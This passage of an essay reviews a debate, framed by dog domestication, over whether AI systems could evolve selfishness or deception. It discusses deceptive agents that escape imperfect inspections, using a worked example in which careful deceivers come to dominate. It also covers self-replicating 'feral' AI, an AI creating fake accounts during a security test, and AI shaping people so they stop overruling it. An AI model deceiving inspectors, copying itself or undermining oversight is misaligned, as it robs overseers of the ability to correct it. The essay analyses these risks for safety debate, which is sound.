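Müller and colleagues also object that the comparison with breeding assumes central control. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify them. Hobbyists, companies and criminals then select for different things, which can undo the developer's careful selection for docility. Some may want a model that gets past filters or keeps users hooked.

Boudry answers that breeding by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people produced the old dog breeds and crop varieties without a central plan. They had different aims and bred dogs for different traits, so having many different people select AI systems should make it less likely that all the systems become selfish. If a criminal builds a harmful model, the harm comes from the criminal's intentions, not from blind evolution.

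This is a good argument against the claim that AI systems in general will become selfish, but it is weaker against the risk of a single dangerous lineage. An aggressive dog endangers the people near it, whereas an AI system that copies itself could spread from one careless user to computers around the world. Different selectors may also share an aim. Nearly everyone who uses an AI agent wants it to finish the task, so they could all favour agents that ignore obstacles, including those that exist for a good reason.

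### Does deception presuppose selfishness?

A capable system might work out which traits its developers are selecting for and fake them. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system could do this, but point out that it would already have to be selfish. Deception therefore can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to explain it, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without developers noticing and selecting against the change.

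Boudry later condensed his essay into a letter to the journal, and responded to the reply with another essay, *What Does AI Want?*, which went further. It argues that deception in biology always serves someone's interest. A moth with misleading wing markings doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but the genes for those markings spread because the markings work. According to the essay, a language model in use has no such interest, so its apparent deception is only an imitation, just as a chatbot that declares its love is only imitating romance.

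The charge of circularity succeeds against natural selection as an explanation of selfishness, but not against the wider worry, because deception doesn't require self-interest. An employee who gains nothing herself may falsify a safety report to help her company meet a deadline. An AI agent may likewise mislead an inspector because the inspector is in the way of its task. Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts while trying to complete a security test, which doesn't require a wish to survive. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that deception could be catastrophic without being Darwinian, but leave such cases out of their argument.

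Deceptive behaviour can spread through training when it succeeds. Reward training makes a reply that fools the grader more probable, even if the model has no lasting self that benefits. If a developer also trains on users' ratings, the same thing can happen after release.

Boudry's best reply is that developers retrain models when they find deception, which puts deceptive models at a disadvantage. But this applies only to the deception developers find. That may not be enough because, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains, imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

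Suppose there are 80 honest AI agents and 20 deceptive ones. In each round, inspectors remove 40% of the deceptive agents, and customers then copy the rest 1.5 times as often as the honest ones because the deceptive agents' reports look better. For every copy an honest agent leaves, a deceptive one leaves 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 on average, so deception gradually dies out.

Now suppose that ten of the deceptive agents are careless and ten are careful, and that their copies inherit the trait. Inspectors catch 70% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones, which is still 40% on average. After one round, the share of deceptive agents has fallen from 20% to about 18%, and the inspections seem to be working. But each careful agent leaves 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 copies for every copy an honest agent leaves, and after ten rounds about 72% of all agents are deceptive. The inspectors could prevent this by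 improving their methods as the agents change, but they would have to know that they were missing something, and the early results would give them reason to think they weren't.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which makes rare disasters hard to rule out. If a system causes a disaster in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks will miss the problem about 90% of the time. At a million tasks a day, the system will cause about 100 disasters daily.

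Boudry answers that breeders judged dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. This worked well enough, but partly because their mistakes were small, since a breeder who misjudged a dog could shut it in a kennel. The precedent is much less useful if a misjudged AI system is better at escaping than its developers are at containing it.

### If AI systems went feral

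Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they did it by exploiting security flaws in the host computers. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities, but warn that the abilities could start the ecosystem scenario. For evolution to occur, the copies must also differ in ways that they pass on and that affect how well they spread.

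Boudry thinks that AI systems will probably go feral at some point, through accident or malice, and that people would find it very hard to eliminate them completely. He doesn't expect a catastrophe, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and decades of competition between computer viruses and antivirus software have produced no final winner. He expects well-behaved AI systems to help track down the feral ones.

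Boudry mentions an important exception: early humans, a uniquely intelligent species, drove several much less intelligent species of large animals to extinction. He replies that feral AI systems would face domesticated AI systems as well as people. This reply assumes that the domesticated systems would be roughly as capable as the feral ones and would remain loyal, so it can't also be evidence that they would remain loyal.

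The two sides disagree more about how close the danger is than about policy. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against irreversible damage. Boudry objects that excessive caution does harm too, and gives the opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops as examples. But he supports a ban on releasing AI agents that replicate themselves. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) ask for a measurable standard, because regulators can't apply the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem until they can tell the two apart.

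### A dog's motives in a more capable mind

A more capable system might lose its friendliness, but it could also keep a dog's motives and still be dangerous. Suppose a dog became far more intelligent than any person but still wanted company, food, play and praise. At present it can get these only from people as they are. With enough power, it could make people more attentive and more generous with food, or replace them with companions who were always available, all without becoming hostile to its owners.

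The research on dogs can't rule out that domestication would fail in this case, because it hasn't established whether dogs want the good of their owners or only what owners provide. The same doubt applies to a model trained to win approval. While people's standards are fixed, the model has to do good work or flatter people. A system that could change those standards could also make people easier to please.

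The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests a way to avoid this problem in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. The intelligent dog is dangerous because it reshapes the world to satisfy its desires, so any flaw in those desires matters a great deal. Carlsmith argues that developers need systems that follow instructions safely and reject opportunities to go rogue, for example by deceiving their developers or seizing resources. Developers don't need to give these systems long-term goals that would be safe to pursue without limit. The motive to reject rogue actions applies to the actions themselves, so the system refuses them even when they would bring about something it wants.

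Such motives could be very unlike ours. A dog might never take food from the kitchen table because it hates the smell of the polish. It doesn't understand that the food belongs to someone else, but the food is safe as long as it stays on that table. Carlsmith thinks a system with strange motives can be similarly safe if it behaves well in every dangerous situation it actually meets. He compares it with image-recognition software. Certain altered pictures fool the software but wouldn't fool a person, yet it can still be reliable enough to use.

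This is a lower standard than following a norm. A system could meet it by merely conforming, provided that it conformed whenever it had a real chance to do serious harm. The lower standard is easier to reach but no easier to verify, because developers can't safely give a system a real opportunity to take control as a test. They have to infer what it would do from milder tests, and the inference is stronger if they know why the system behaved well in them.

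Carlsmith admits that unfamiliar motives make such predictions harder. A system that also has long-term goals might look for the nearest plan its rules don't exclude, or pretend to have good motives during training. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on the restraint of systems more intelligent than people. He is more hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which could help people make the next generation safe.

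### People as the domesticated party

Some writers have reversed the comparison, putting people in the place of the dog. Boudry and Friederich recount that the novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. More recently, Noah Smith has suggested that people may end up as the pets of AI systems.

Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis to be stronger. Boudry thinks it explains nothing to say that a domesticated species controls people. He argues that one could just as well claim that cocker spaniels' genes manipulate people by making the dogs cute, when people simply like cute dogs and breed them. He is right about spaniels, because they can't plan how to influence their owners, but a capable AI system could.

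Most of what these writers have in mind would be closer to taming people than to domesticating them, because the AI system would change people's habits within a few years and not their genes. Such a system wouldn't need to threaten anyone, because people who enjoy its company and depend on its advice may stop wanting to overrule it.

The reversed comparison also shows that being treated well doesn't mean being in control. There are far more dogs than wolves, and many dogs live comfortably, but a pet dog can't decide whether to breed, where to live or what happens when its owner loses interest. People could likewise live well under very capable AI systems but no longer be able to change them.
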